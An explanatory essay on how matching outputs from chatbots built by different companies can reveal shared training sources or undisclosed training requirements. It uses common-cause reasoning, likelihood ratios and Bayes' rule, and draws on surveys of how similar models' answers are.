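# Inferring Hidden Training Requirements from Matching Outputs of Independent AI Models

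## How unrelated models can come to say the same thing

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Several companies build such models separately, from training material they mostly keep private, and offer them to the public as chatbots. Users and researchers have noticed that chatbots from unrelated companies often give the same answer, sometimes in the same words. Such a match is a clue to how the companies trained their models. Both models may have learned from the same text, or one company may have trained its model on the output of another's. A rule may also have required several companies to train for the same answer. If nobody has disclosed that rule, matching outputs may be the only evidence of it visible to outsiders.

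The forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes a small example from 2025, in which OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the request "Tell me a funny joke". All three returned the same pun, that scientists don't trust atoms because they "make up everything". Claude and Gemini used identical wording, and o3 added one word to the question. When each model gave five more jokes, the only overlap was a pun about skeletons from Claude and Gemini. Asked for their "#1 fact about the ocean", all three gave its share of the world's oxygen production, but each worded it differently.

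One request per model is weak evidence, but later surveys have been much more extensive, including *The One-Word Census* (2026), which covered 105 models. Two of the ocean answers may agree for a reason unrelated to training. The o3 model searched the web before answering, and Gemini's displayed reasoning cites numbered search results, so both may have drawn on the same web pages that ranked at the top of a search that day.

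### How developers build an assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and shared wording can enter at any of them. Commercial developers publish few details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for one family of models. The Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, released the models together with their training data.

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. The Olmo team trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) at this stage. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably behave like an assistant. A joke that appears on many web pages becomes a likely continuation at this stage. After the main run, the Olmo team trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected material and deliberately included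 instructions and worked reasoning, so a base model can learn to write like an assistant before the formal training to make it one begins.

All later training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts paired with the desired answers. The smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 2.27 million such examples. Other companies' models generated many of the answers. Alibaba's QwQ-32B was used for much of the code and instruction-following data, and DeepSeek's R1 was used for chat and safety. Olmo 3 therefore learned to imitate R1's chat answers, including any phrases R1 used often.

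Preference training, which comes next, rewards answers that people or other models rate higher, and can make one of several likely answers the usual one. For Olmo 3, the team skipped the rating and built 200,000 pairs in which the preferred answer always came from Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from a far smaller Qwen 3 model. A last round of reinforcement learning then rewarded answers that passed an automatic check or scored well with a judge model.

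Ettinger and colleagues knew that answers borrowed from other models carry traces of their origin. They report filtering out examples that mentioned other developers, along with reasoning that contained too much Chinese text or reflected Chinese political values. Such a filter catches names and topics but has no obvious way to catch a joke that the source model often repeats.

The last place where wording can enter is the serving layer, meaning the system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and filters that a provider adds around a model. This layer is separate from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If two providers write similar system prompts, or set their filters to return the same stock refusal, their chatbots' answers will match even where the underlying models' answers would not.

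### Candidate causes of a match

Seven explanations can account for a match between two models, and more than one may apply to the same match.

1. Shared web text. Developers draw on overlapping collections of web pages, especially those derived from the public archive Common Crawl, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out. Example: two models repeat a pun that both met on joke sites.
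2. Shared post-training datasets or contractors. Example: Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce fine-tuning data, has had Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among its clients, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).
3. Direct distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Example: Olmo 3 learned chat answers from DeepSeek R1.
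4. Indirect distillation, in which a model's output reaches the web and a later developer collects it unawares. Example: someone posts a chatbot's joke, and the next generation of models trains on the post.
5. A common training requirement. Example: two developers sell to the same government, whose contracts demand neutral answers on political questions.
6. Similar methods that arrive at the same obvious answer. Example: raters at two companies, with no contact between them, both prefer a clean and harmless pun.
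7. Chance. Example: if two models each tell the atoms joke on 12% of requests, both will tell it on about 1.4% of paired requests with nothing else connecting them.

A shared contractor is weaker evidence of shared data than it looks. The Next Web describes Mercor's datasets as bespoke, so two clients need not receive the same examples. The same people may still write examples for both clients, following similar instructions. Verdict, a business news site, reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all used Surge AI, a competitor of Mercor.

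Distillation is common and often done openly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It also accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of taking more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A student model can be expected to match its teacher whether or not the distillation was permitted, so a match alone does not show whether anyone broke a rule.

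Shared web text must be part of the reason unrelated models tell the atoms joke. The joke appears in nearly the same words in *Toward a Quantum Theory of Humor* (2017), years before public chatbots. For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from OpenAI's ChatGPT, using ten differently worded prompts and a new conversation for each request. Over 90% of the responses were one of the same 25 jokes, and the atoms joke came up 119 times. All 25 were easy to find on the web in exactly the same wording.

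That explains why the joke was available to every model, but not why three models in 2025 chose it over the many other puns on the same sites. In the 2023 counts it was the fourth most frequent, behind jokes about a scarecrow (140), a tomato (122) and a maths book (121). The writer of the forum post suspected indirect distillation and called the idea untested. A commenter proposed that raters everywhere settle on the same few crowd-pleasers, and added that developers distil one another's models and train on the same public datasets. The 2017 paper slightly supports the point about raters' taste, though a handful of jokes from one old study is weak evidence. In that study, the atoms joke scored 3.16 for funniness, against 2.84 for a pun about trees that log in to the internet and 2.58 for one about carpenters and fingernails.

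Jentzsch and Kersting also considered whether OpenAI had given ChatGPT a fixed list of jokes, which would be a deliberate choice by the developer and the closest thing here to a hidden rule. They argued against it because random draws from a list should produce each joke about equally often, whereas the top four jokes made up about half of the total and the bottom thirteen of the 25 appeared fewer than 20 times each. This argument works only against a list in which every joke has equal odds. Still, nobody has suggested why a developer would be obliged to favour this pun, and the ordinary causes are enough to explain it.

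Researchers who have studied sameness on a much larger scale have not agreed on its cause either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which compared many models on open-ended questions, says the exact causes are unclear because training details are proprietary, and suggests shared data pipelines or contamination by AI-written text as possibilities. Its lead author, Liwei Jiang, was more definite when speaking to the US broadcaster KQED, and attributed the sameness to the alignment step of post-training, which favours safe, consensus answers. For anyone looking for hidden rules, a match points to a common source somewhere if the data are responsible, but the alignment step could produce the same match among developers who share nothing except a wish to please their users.

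### Training requirements

A training requirement is a behaviour that a developer must train a model to show because a law, regulator, contract or the developer's own policy requires it. It is hidden if outsiders are not told about it. Many rules about chatbots are entirely public, and some are not strictly about training.

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, is an example of an open rule. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking they were talking to a human, the operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human". For users it knows to be minors, the operator must repeat the notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. Operators must also keep a protocol against content that encourages suicide, including referrals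 to a crisis service for users at risk, and publish the details. The law firm ZwillGen notes similar disclosure duties in Colorado, Utah, Maine and the European Union. When two competing companion chatbots give much the same notice or refer a user to the same hotline, the law is the likely reason.

SB 243 applies to the operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available in the state, and doesn't specify how the operator must give the notice. An operator could train the model to give it, write it into the system prompt, or display it in a banner outside the model. Only the first method involves training, so an outsider who sees the notice could correctly infer that the law requires it but wrongly conclude that the developer trained the model to give it.

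A requirement can also come from a regulator's test that a model must pass before release, as in China, or from a contract. In the White House budget office memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into new contracts for language models. Under the memorandum, agencies should make the relevant terms material to payment so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy (2026) applied the policy to its own purchases in a May 2026 letter.

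The principles are public, but what a vendor does to satisfy them may not be. Vought allows agencies to ask about training steps that affect factual accuracy, about system prompts and filters, and about any changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulation. The memorandum advises agencies, where practicable, not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. A government buyer can therefore learn of a requirement that the public never sees, but may be unable to verify the vendor's description of it.

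Companies also write internal documents that set rules for how their models should behave. Such a rule applies only to one company's models, so it can explain a match between two companies' models only if both companies adopted the same rule or one copied the other's model or policy. A rule that sets a goal, such as neutrality, would lead to similar positions in different words. A word-for-word match must therefore come from either a rule that dictates the sentence or one of the other causes.

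### What outsiders can examine

How well someone can separate these causes depends on their access to the models. An outsider with the least access sees only the text a chatbot returns. Jentzsch and Kersting were in this position. OpenAI offered no official programming interface to ChatGPT at the time, so they sent their prompts through the website, at no more than 74 an hour. Text alone can reveal a good deal if there is enough of it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier identified with 97.1% accuracy which of five chatbots had written a given answer. The atoms joke appears among the paper's own examples, so models that are easy to tell apart by style can still share a joke.

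Some providers also release token probabilities, which a model uses to pick each next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the atoms joke gives the chance that the model will produce exactly that wording in reply to a given prompt. An outsider who sees only the text has to estimate that chance by sending the prompt hundreds of times.

Open weights reveal more, because anyone can download the model and run it without the provider's serving layer. But a developer may release only the final model. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3 32B but not of its base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note, so nobody outside the company can check which behaviors were present before post-training.

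Intermediate checkpoints, copies of a model saved between training stages, fill that gap. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, assembled 21 of them from seven model lines, with a base model, an SFT model and a further-trained model for each. Asking all three models in a line the same question can show the stage at which an answer first becomes common. Researchers need to check that each model was trained from the one before it. For the InternLM2 line, the obvious candidate for the base model had received extra pretraining that the SFT model's true parent had not, so the study used the parent. A researcher who used the wrong base model could have attributed to SFT a difference that came from pretraining.

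The fullest access to a model includes its training data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release that includes data mixtures, training code and checkpoints from every major stage. Researchers can search such data for a phrase and, with enough computing power, retrain the model on an altered version. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) restarted the training of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, from a saved checkpoint and replaced chosen passages with substitutes, while keeping the published settings and data order. Any consistent difference between the retrained model and its control is evidence of what those passages did. Outsiders can't run that experiment on o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro because the developers have released neither the weights nor the data.

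## When a match points to a common source

An outsider without the weights or the training data has to reason backwards from a match to its cause. The best-known account of this kind of reasoning is the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's, in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó quotes the short version in *The Common Cause Principle*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a ...". When both lamps in a room go out at once, people look for a blown fuse because two bulbs rarely fail together by chance.

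### From coincidence to correlation

The exact version concerns events that can recur. Two events A and B are positively correlated if they occur together more often than their separate rates would produce:

p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B)

Under the principle described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), a correlation between events A and B arises because A causes B, B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. For two chatbots, the first two possibilities mean that one was distilled from the other. The third includes shared text, shared contractors and a common training requirement. C must make both A and B more probable. It must also "screen off" one from the other, meaning that A and B are independent among the cases where C occurred, and also among the cases where it did not.

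Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 80% on those nights and 10% on the others, or 17% overall. If their illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but they are both ill on 7.3%. This correlation supports the conclusion that tainted food sometimes causes the illnesses, but even on a night when both actors are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is only 88%.

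A single shared joke cannot show that two models' outputs are correlated, and neither can asking for the joke repeatedly. Training has already fixed both models' weights, so their replies to the same prompt are statistically independent unless something such as a web search connects them. The probability that both chatbots tell the atoms joke is therefore the product of their individual probabilities of telling it, even if one company trained its model entirely on the other's output. The correlation appears across many prompts, when both models tend to favour a particular wording on the same questions.

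Historical linguists also count matches to infer a common source. English words that begin with *f* often have Spanish counterparts that begin with *p*, such as *father* and *padre*, and the correlation across the whole word list is evidence that both languages inherited a consonant from a common ancestor. The sounds don't have to be similar. Latin *du-* regularly corresponds to Armenian *erk-*, as in *duo* and *erku* ("two"), and linguists treat that as evidence of common descent too. By the same reasoning, two chatbots that refuse the same odd assortment of questions may have a common source even if they word every refusal differently.

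A correlation can also have two common causes at once, and controlling for one leaves the correlation that the other produces. Researchers therefore need to measure how often unrelated models match, because only matches above that baseline need a special explanation.

### Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the principle is false. In *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001), he pointed out that two quantities will be correlated whenever both rise steadily, even if they are unrelated. San Pedro's later reassessment, *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces Sober's invented figures. Over eight years, the sea level rises from 22 to 31 and the price of bread from 4 to 20. Each is above its own average in four of those years. If the two were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years, but both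 are above average in half of them because the four years are the same. Sober attributes this to each quantity rising for separate reasons.

Kevin Hoover replied that the figures show an association in a sample, which need not reflect a correlation in the underlying probabilities. Each year's sea level is close to the previous year's, so eight yearly readings are not eight independent draws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar defence, with the caveat that it may exclude too much. It would also exclude the theatre troupe, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. Daniel Steel accepted the correlation as genuine and attributed it to mixing. Two quantities that are independent within each of two periods can be correlated when the periods are pooled, if both are low in the early period and high in the late one. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense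 correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems with the defences and proposed a revised principle.

Philosophers have not settled the dispute, but the practical lesson for chatbots is the same whoever is right. If two companies' chatbots both became more cautious over three years, that would be poor evidence of a shared rule, because each company could have been responding to complaints from its own users. *The Common Cause Principle* (Arntzenius, 1992) discusses Sober's example under the heading "Similar Laws of Evolution", which also fits competing developers. A sudden change in both chatbots in the same week would be much better evidence of a shared rule, because we wouldn't expect it from a slow trend.

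Sober also drew on evolutionary biology's distinction between homology, a similarity that two species inherited from a common ancestor, and homoplasy, a similarity that arose separately in each line, as wings did in birds and bats. If raters' similar tastes led several models to the atoms joke, their shared joke would be an example of homoplasy.

One formal result seems to favour Reichenbach. Hofer-Szabó and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of correlations, one can enlarge the set of events under consideration to include a common cause for each correlation. San Pedro thinks the result can be defended, but concedes that one can fairly ask whether the added events have any physical meaning. The theorem is a warning to anyone looking for hidden training requirements, because one can always think of a secret rule that would account for a match. The fact that a rule would account for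 the match is therefore no evidence that the rule exists.

Sober preferred to compare hypotheses by how probable each makes the observation. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability under one hypothesis by its probability under another.

### Why shared errors count for more

If two chatbots both give Paris as the capital of France, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, because they would almost certainly have agreed with or without copying. The ratio is high only for an answer that a model would be unlikely to reach by itself. Unlike most correct answers, errors and arbitrary choices often meet this condition, and people in several trades have relied on them to detect copying.

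The oldest of these trades is textual criticism, the study of how scribes altered texts as they copied them. The author's manuscript is lost for most Greek and Latin works, so scholars must work out which surviving copies descend from which. The standard method is named after Karl Lachmann, a nineteenth-century German philologist, though Paul Maas wrote down its rules. Ziffer's *Stemmatologisches* (2021) traces Maas's first definitions of the key terms to a single page from October 1935. Maas called the mistakes that are useful for this work *Leitfehler*, or indicative errors. The Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's entry *error (indicative)* quotes his explanation that he modelled the term on index fossils, which geologists use to recognise an epoch.

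The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* describes an error as useful if several copyists could not easily have made it independently and a later copyist could not easily have corrected it. It adds that some scholars treat this as a matter of degree and give errors different weights. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from manuscripts of a work by Thomas Aquinas. One manuscript has *omnia existentia* ("all existing things"), which the context requires, while two others have *divina existentia* ("divine existing things"). If each of those two also has mistakes showing that the other was not copied from it, both must go back to a lost copy that already had the wrong word. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the work is a commentary on a book about the divine names, and two scribes might each have written "divine" out of habit.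 Maas advised looking at a manuscript's whole profile before deciding which others it is related to.

Some slips are so natural that sharing them is almost no evidence of a common source. Willis (1994), in *The Science of Blunders*, reports that no two words are confused more often in Latin manuscripts than *voluntas* ("will") and *voluptas* ("pleasure"). Popular misconceptions are similar for chatbots, since a model could pick one up from any of thousands of web pages. Critics can also agree because they are all correct. Willis gives an example from *Northanger Abbey*, where a carriage with three people in it "conveyed the two from the Abbey", and several critics independently proposed that Jane Austen had written "trio".

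Maas also had a test for independence, quoted in the Lexicon of Scholarly Editing's entry *error (separative)*. A manuscript B does not derive from A if A contains an error that B lacks and that nobody working in the time between A and B could have corrected by conjecture. This test is much weaker for language models, because a student model that lacks its teacher's mistake may have learned the right answer from other training data. Scribes caused the same difficulty when they consulted two manuscripts at once. Textual critics call this contamination, and Maas admitted that his method had no remedy for it. Every large language model is contaminated in this sense, because it learns from a huge number of sources.

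Some mapmakers deliberately add a trap street, which does not exist, so that a rival who copies the map will copy the street too. In the 1930s the General Drafting Company put an invented hamlet called Agloe on its map of New York State. When Agloe later appeared on a Rand McNally map, General Drafting suspected copying. Rand McNally answered that an Agloe General Store stood at the spot. The store's owner had taken the name from a map. Other mapmakers could therefore get the invented name from the store, much as a chatbot's phrase spreads by indirect distillation.

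Statisticians who look for copying in multiple-choice exams have quantified how much more a shared error suggests copying than a shared correct answer does. Suppose that 70% of students choose the right answer to a question, 24% choose a tempting wrong one, and 2% choose each of the three remaining options. A student who copies from a neighbour will match whatever the neighbour chose. If the neighbour was right, an honest student would have matched anyway with probability 70%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of copying is 1/0.70, or about 1.4. The ratio is about 4 for the tempting wrong answer and 50 for one of the rare ones. James Wollack's 1997 omega index refines the calculation by estimating how likely a student of a given ability is to choose each option, then comparing the expected number of matches with the actual number. Two students who had the same bad teacher can still share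 rare mistakes without copying, so examiners also check who sat near whom.

Courts in the United States face the same problem in copyright cases. A plaintiff usually has to show that the defendant had access to the earlier work, but a "striking similarity" between the two works can help make up for missing proof of access. In *Selle v. Gibb* (1984), songwriter Ronald Selle accused the Bee Gees of taking the melody of "How Deep Is Your Love" from one of his songs. A jury agreed, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and a federal appeals court upheld the judge. The appeals court required a similarity that only copying could explain, ruling out coincidence, independent creation and an earlier source common to both works. Few matches between chatbots could meet that standard, because their training data contain so many possible earlier sources.

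### Counting phrases with Bayes' rule

A likelihood ratio measures how far an observation should change someone's mind. Where they end up also depends on where they started. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two chatbots share three unusual phrases. A "special source" here means anything beyond ordinary overlap in web text, such as distillation, a shared post-training dataset or a common training requirement. Before seeing the phrases, an investigator puts the odds of a special source at 1 to 99, a probability of 1%. The investigator also estimates that the second model would have a 60% chance of using each of the first model's phrases if there were a special source and a 3% chance if there were not. Each phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 60/3, or 20.

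If the phrases are independent pieces of evidence, their ratios multiply:

(1/99) × 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000/99, or about 81 to 1

The probability of a special source rises from 1% to almost 99%. But suppose that all three phrases come from one web page that both companies collected. A model that learned the first phrase from that page probably learned the other two as well, so the second and third add nothing. The three phrases count once:

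(1/99) × 20 = 20/99

That is a probability of about 17%. Both calculations use the same phrases and differ only in whether the phrases reached the models separately.

*Math on trial (Pt 1)* (Pamplin, 2015) lists this mistake first among mathematical errors that have misled courts. Its example is the case of Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted of murdering her two baby sons. An expert witness told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring the estimated chance of a single such death, about one in 8,500, which treated the two deaths as independent. But a family's genes and home can make a second death more likely after a first. An appeal court quashed her conviction in 2003.

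An investigator rarely knows whether the phrases are independent, and even a small doubt makes a large difference. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the phrases always occur together, so that a model has either all of them or none, and that this chance is the same whether or not there is a special source. The results are as follows.

| Phrases shared | Probability of a special source if the phrases are certainly independent | Probability if there is a 1% chance that they travel as a block |
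|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | 99% | 87% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 74% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 29% |

After the third phrase, further matches make a special source less probable. A special source that passes on each phrase with probability 60% would pass on all ten only about 0.6% of the time, so a full match looks more like a block. *Statistics suggests that unanimous agreement in witnessed events may be sign of an error* (2016) quotes a research abstract that describes the same effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests for prime numbers. According to the abstract, even a very low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence surprisingly hard to reach. For chatbots, ten phrases from one answer may therefore be weaker evidence than three phrases from answers on unrelated subjects.

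### When several causes predict the same words

A high probability of a special source does not identify which source it was. Suppose the investigator had divided the original 1% into 0.6% for distillation, 0.3% for a shared dataset and 0.1% for a common training requirement, and that all three would produce the phrases with the same probability. After three independent phrases, the figures are about 59%, 30% and 10%. Each is about a hundred times larger, but distillation is still six times as probable as a common training requirement. More phrases of the same kind would bring the total closer to 100% without changing that ratio.

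An observation changes the odds between two causes only if it is more likely under one than the other. Suppose the suspected teacher has a rare misspelling, which the student would reproduce with probability 50% if distillation caused the match but only 1% if a training requirement did. If the odds of distillation against a requirement were 6 to 1, finding the misspelling in the student's output raises them to 300 to 1. The odds of distillation against a shared dataset may not change, because the dataset may contain the same misspelling.

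The causes can also act together. A developer may train a model to follow a rule, and another company may then distil that model into its own, passing on the behaviour. The requirement would then have shaped both models' answers, even though only the first developer was subject to it.

### Predictions that separate the causes

Six questions can help to tell the causes apart. Some predictions are firm because they follow from the order of events or from what a test removes. For example, a student model can't learn from a teacher's output before that output exists. If a sentence disappears when someone runs the same open weights without the serving layer, that layer caused it. Even these predictions depend on comparing the right versions, since a provider may update a hosted model without notice, and the released weights may be a different version.

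The other predictions rest on guesses about how a developer would carry out a rule. A developer could train for a government's rule only in the language its regulator tests, so the rule might not shape answers in other languages. Swapping the country named in a question shows whether the name changes the model's answer, but not why, because web pages also discuss different countries in different ways. The date an answer first appeared can also mislead, if it came soon after both a law taking effect and a rival releasing a popular model.

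A shared rare error is stronger evidence, particularly if unrelated reference models do not make it. It indicates that the models share a source text, though usually not which one. The absence of shared rare errors is weaker evidence against a common source, because a developer may have filtered them out.

| Question | Result to look for | What it indicates | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wording already likely in the base model? | Unlikely in the base model, likely in the model trained from it | Post-training made the wording common | Firm, if the base model is the true parent |
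| | Already likely in the base model | Shared web text or indirect distillation | Suggestive, because developers also put instruction data into pretraining |
| Does it change with language? | The match exists in only one language | A particular text or dataset in that language | Suggestive |
| | The same position appears in every language | A general rule or a shared method | Suggestive, because models carry what they learn from one language to another |
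| Does it change when only the country named is swapped? | The answer changes consistently | The model treats that country differently | Firm about the difference, suggestive about a rule |
| | The answer stays the same | A general habit, or a rule that covers all countries | Fairly firm against a rule about that country alone |
| When did it first appear? | In the supposed student before the supposed teacher's output existed | Distillation in that direction did not introduce it | Firm, if the dates and versions are right |
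| | Soon after a rule took effect | A training requirement | Suggestive |
| Does it come with the teacher's rare errors? | Several unrelated rare errors are shared | Distillation, or a dataset containing the teacher's output | Fairly firm for a common text, suggestive about which |
| | None are shared | A cause other than distillation | Suggestive, because developers filter their data |
| Does it survive when open weights are run without the serving layer? | It disappears | A system prompt or filter produced it | Firm, if the version and settings are the same |
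| | It remains | The behaviour is in the weights | Firm about the weights, silent about which stage of training put it there |

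## How much sameness is normal across many models

To apply Bayes' rule to a real match, an investigator needs a measurement of how often models agree when they have no special source in common. Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 provide one, but their results depend heavily on what counts as a match. For example, two models that make the same point in different words match by some measures but not others.

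### Similar meaning in open-ended replies

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 replies to each request from every model. Their main results cover 25 of these models. They compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate AI model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and texts on unrelated subjects score close to 0.

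The average similarity between two models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's qwen-max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some replies shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models also wrote an identical nine-word motto for a self-help page, but both came from Alibaba, which could explain the match.

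A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know what score to expect from any two replies. For reference, Jiang and colleagues paired replies at random from the whole collection, and these pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2. They noted that this was not a matched baseline. Most random pairs answer different requests, whereas two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary, whoever wrote them.

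Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter comparison from the original replies of 43 models. They paired replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs, they grouped replies to 50 requests by their embeddings and, as a check, had an AI model label the main idea of 100 replies to each of 15 requests. The pairs' median similarity was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. With the first method, 32% of pairs passed 0.8, the level that the original work treated as a sign of convergence, and with the second, 20% did. Only about 0.05% of pairs answering different requests passed that level.

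Some sameness remains after this correction. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 1.9 to 3.1 times the stricter baseline. However, this test compared outputs from the same model, so it does not show how far the similarity between two different models exceeds the baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that, when asked for a metaphor involving time, models compared time to a river in 90.2% of the original replies. In a new sample from 15 other models, the share was 80.5%. The comparison is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and people might choose it almost as often. The researchers tried to check this by collecting human answers online, but dropped the pilot because they suspected that AI had written most of the answers.

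Another statistic in *Artificial Hivemind* has the same weakness. For each request, the researchers pooled all 1,250 replies from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight models on average. The 50 would come from one model if every model had a completely separate style, and from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Nobody has measured what the number would be for 25 independently developed models, so it is unclear whether eight is a lot.

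### The same point in different words

Embeddings register meaning much better than wording. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, therefore compared replies on 25 separate features, including vocabulary, grammar and the use of lists. Eighteen models answered 279 requests, with at least 30 usable replies per model to each. For every feature, the researchers calculated three average distances: between two replies by the same model (D_intra), between replies by two different models (D_inter), and between replies drawn at random from all models and requests (D_random). They combined these into a normalized similarity:

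N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

If N is 1, two different models are as close to each other as one model is to itself. If N is 0, they are no closer than random replies. The three distances for embeddings were 0.101, 0.176 and 0.895:

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91

By this measure, changing the model makes little difference to what a reply says. N was much lower for wording. It was 0.34 for BLEU, a score based on short word sequences two texts share, and about 0.5 for ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. For models' conventions for opening and closing a reply, N was about 0.1.

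It is normal for two models to give the same advice, but identical sentences are more informative about their training. Models may be becoming more similar in content but less similar in style. Across five families of open models, the embedding distance between families fell by 10% from 2024 to 2026, while the distance between their closing conventions rose by 169%.

N is better for ranking features than for setting a threshold. A model may close its replies the same way whatever the request. Random pairs of replies are then hardly further apart on that feature than pairs answering the same request, which pushes N towards zero. For this reason, Qiu and colleagues treat N as a relative ranking and report the raw distances alongside it.

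### One-word answers

Exact matching avoids the dispute over embeddings. For *The One-Word Census*, Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model received each prompt eight times, with no system prompt. Two answers matched only if they were the same word, ignoring minor differences such as plurals and spelling variants.

Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unexpected it is given what all the other models said:

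s(a) = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (T + V)]

Here n is the number of times the other models gave answer a, T is the total number of answers they gave to that prompt, and V is the number of distinct answers. Suppose T is 800 and V is 20. An answer that appeared 400 times has a surprisal of −log₂(401/820), or about 1 bit. An answer that no other model gave has a surprisal of −log₂(1/820), or about 9.7 bits. Adding 1 to n keeps the surprisal of a new answer finite.

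A model's overall score is the average over its answers, measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the model's answers are half as likely among the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Oak accounted for 95% of trees, hammer for 95% of tools and carrot for 92% of vegetables. In the median category, the most common answer had a share of 58%. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" in 372 of 816 answers (46%) and the runner-up, "apple", in 44. The share of "serendipity" was 49% among the 87 models from major laboratories and 28% among the other 18, so small or unusual models did not cause this concentration.

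The one-word instruction did not cause most of these top answers either. Without it, oak still led with 95% of answers. Names were an exception, as the most common painter was Picasso with the instruction and Vincent van Gogh without it.

Parikh found that a word's frequency in ordinary text only partly explains which answers models favor. The most popular answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot", yet models gave it in only 4 of 828 answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen among their own answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would have had an average share of 12%, compared with the 63% observed. More frequent words did tend to be more popular within a category. The further concentration seems to come from training, and Parikh's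 tests on open models point mainly to supervised fine-tuning.

Anyone who finds two chatbots sharing an unusual word has to measure how rare it is in the output of other models, because a word that is rare in English can still be a standard choice among language models.

Models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same second one, so their answers are not much more varied. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments named other than ketchup, and Tesla made up 95% of the inventors named other than Edison. When 44 models in an earlier panel were asked to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

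### How often people agree

Psychologists recorded the examples that US undergraduates listed for various categories around 2004. Parikh compared the models' answers with the students' in the 20 categories that appeared in both sets. The most popular answer in each category made up, on average, 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20 categories. Only 31% of the students listed oak first among trees. For fruits, 14% listed orange first, while models named orange in 3 of 828 answers.

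The comparison is approximate. The students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one word at a time. Six categories were worded differently, so Parikh reran them on 44 models with the students' wording. The 20 categories also tend to have an obvious favourite, and American undergraduates are probably less varied than people in general. The two exceptions were occupations, where the shares were almost equal, and countries, where 66% of the students named their own.

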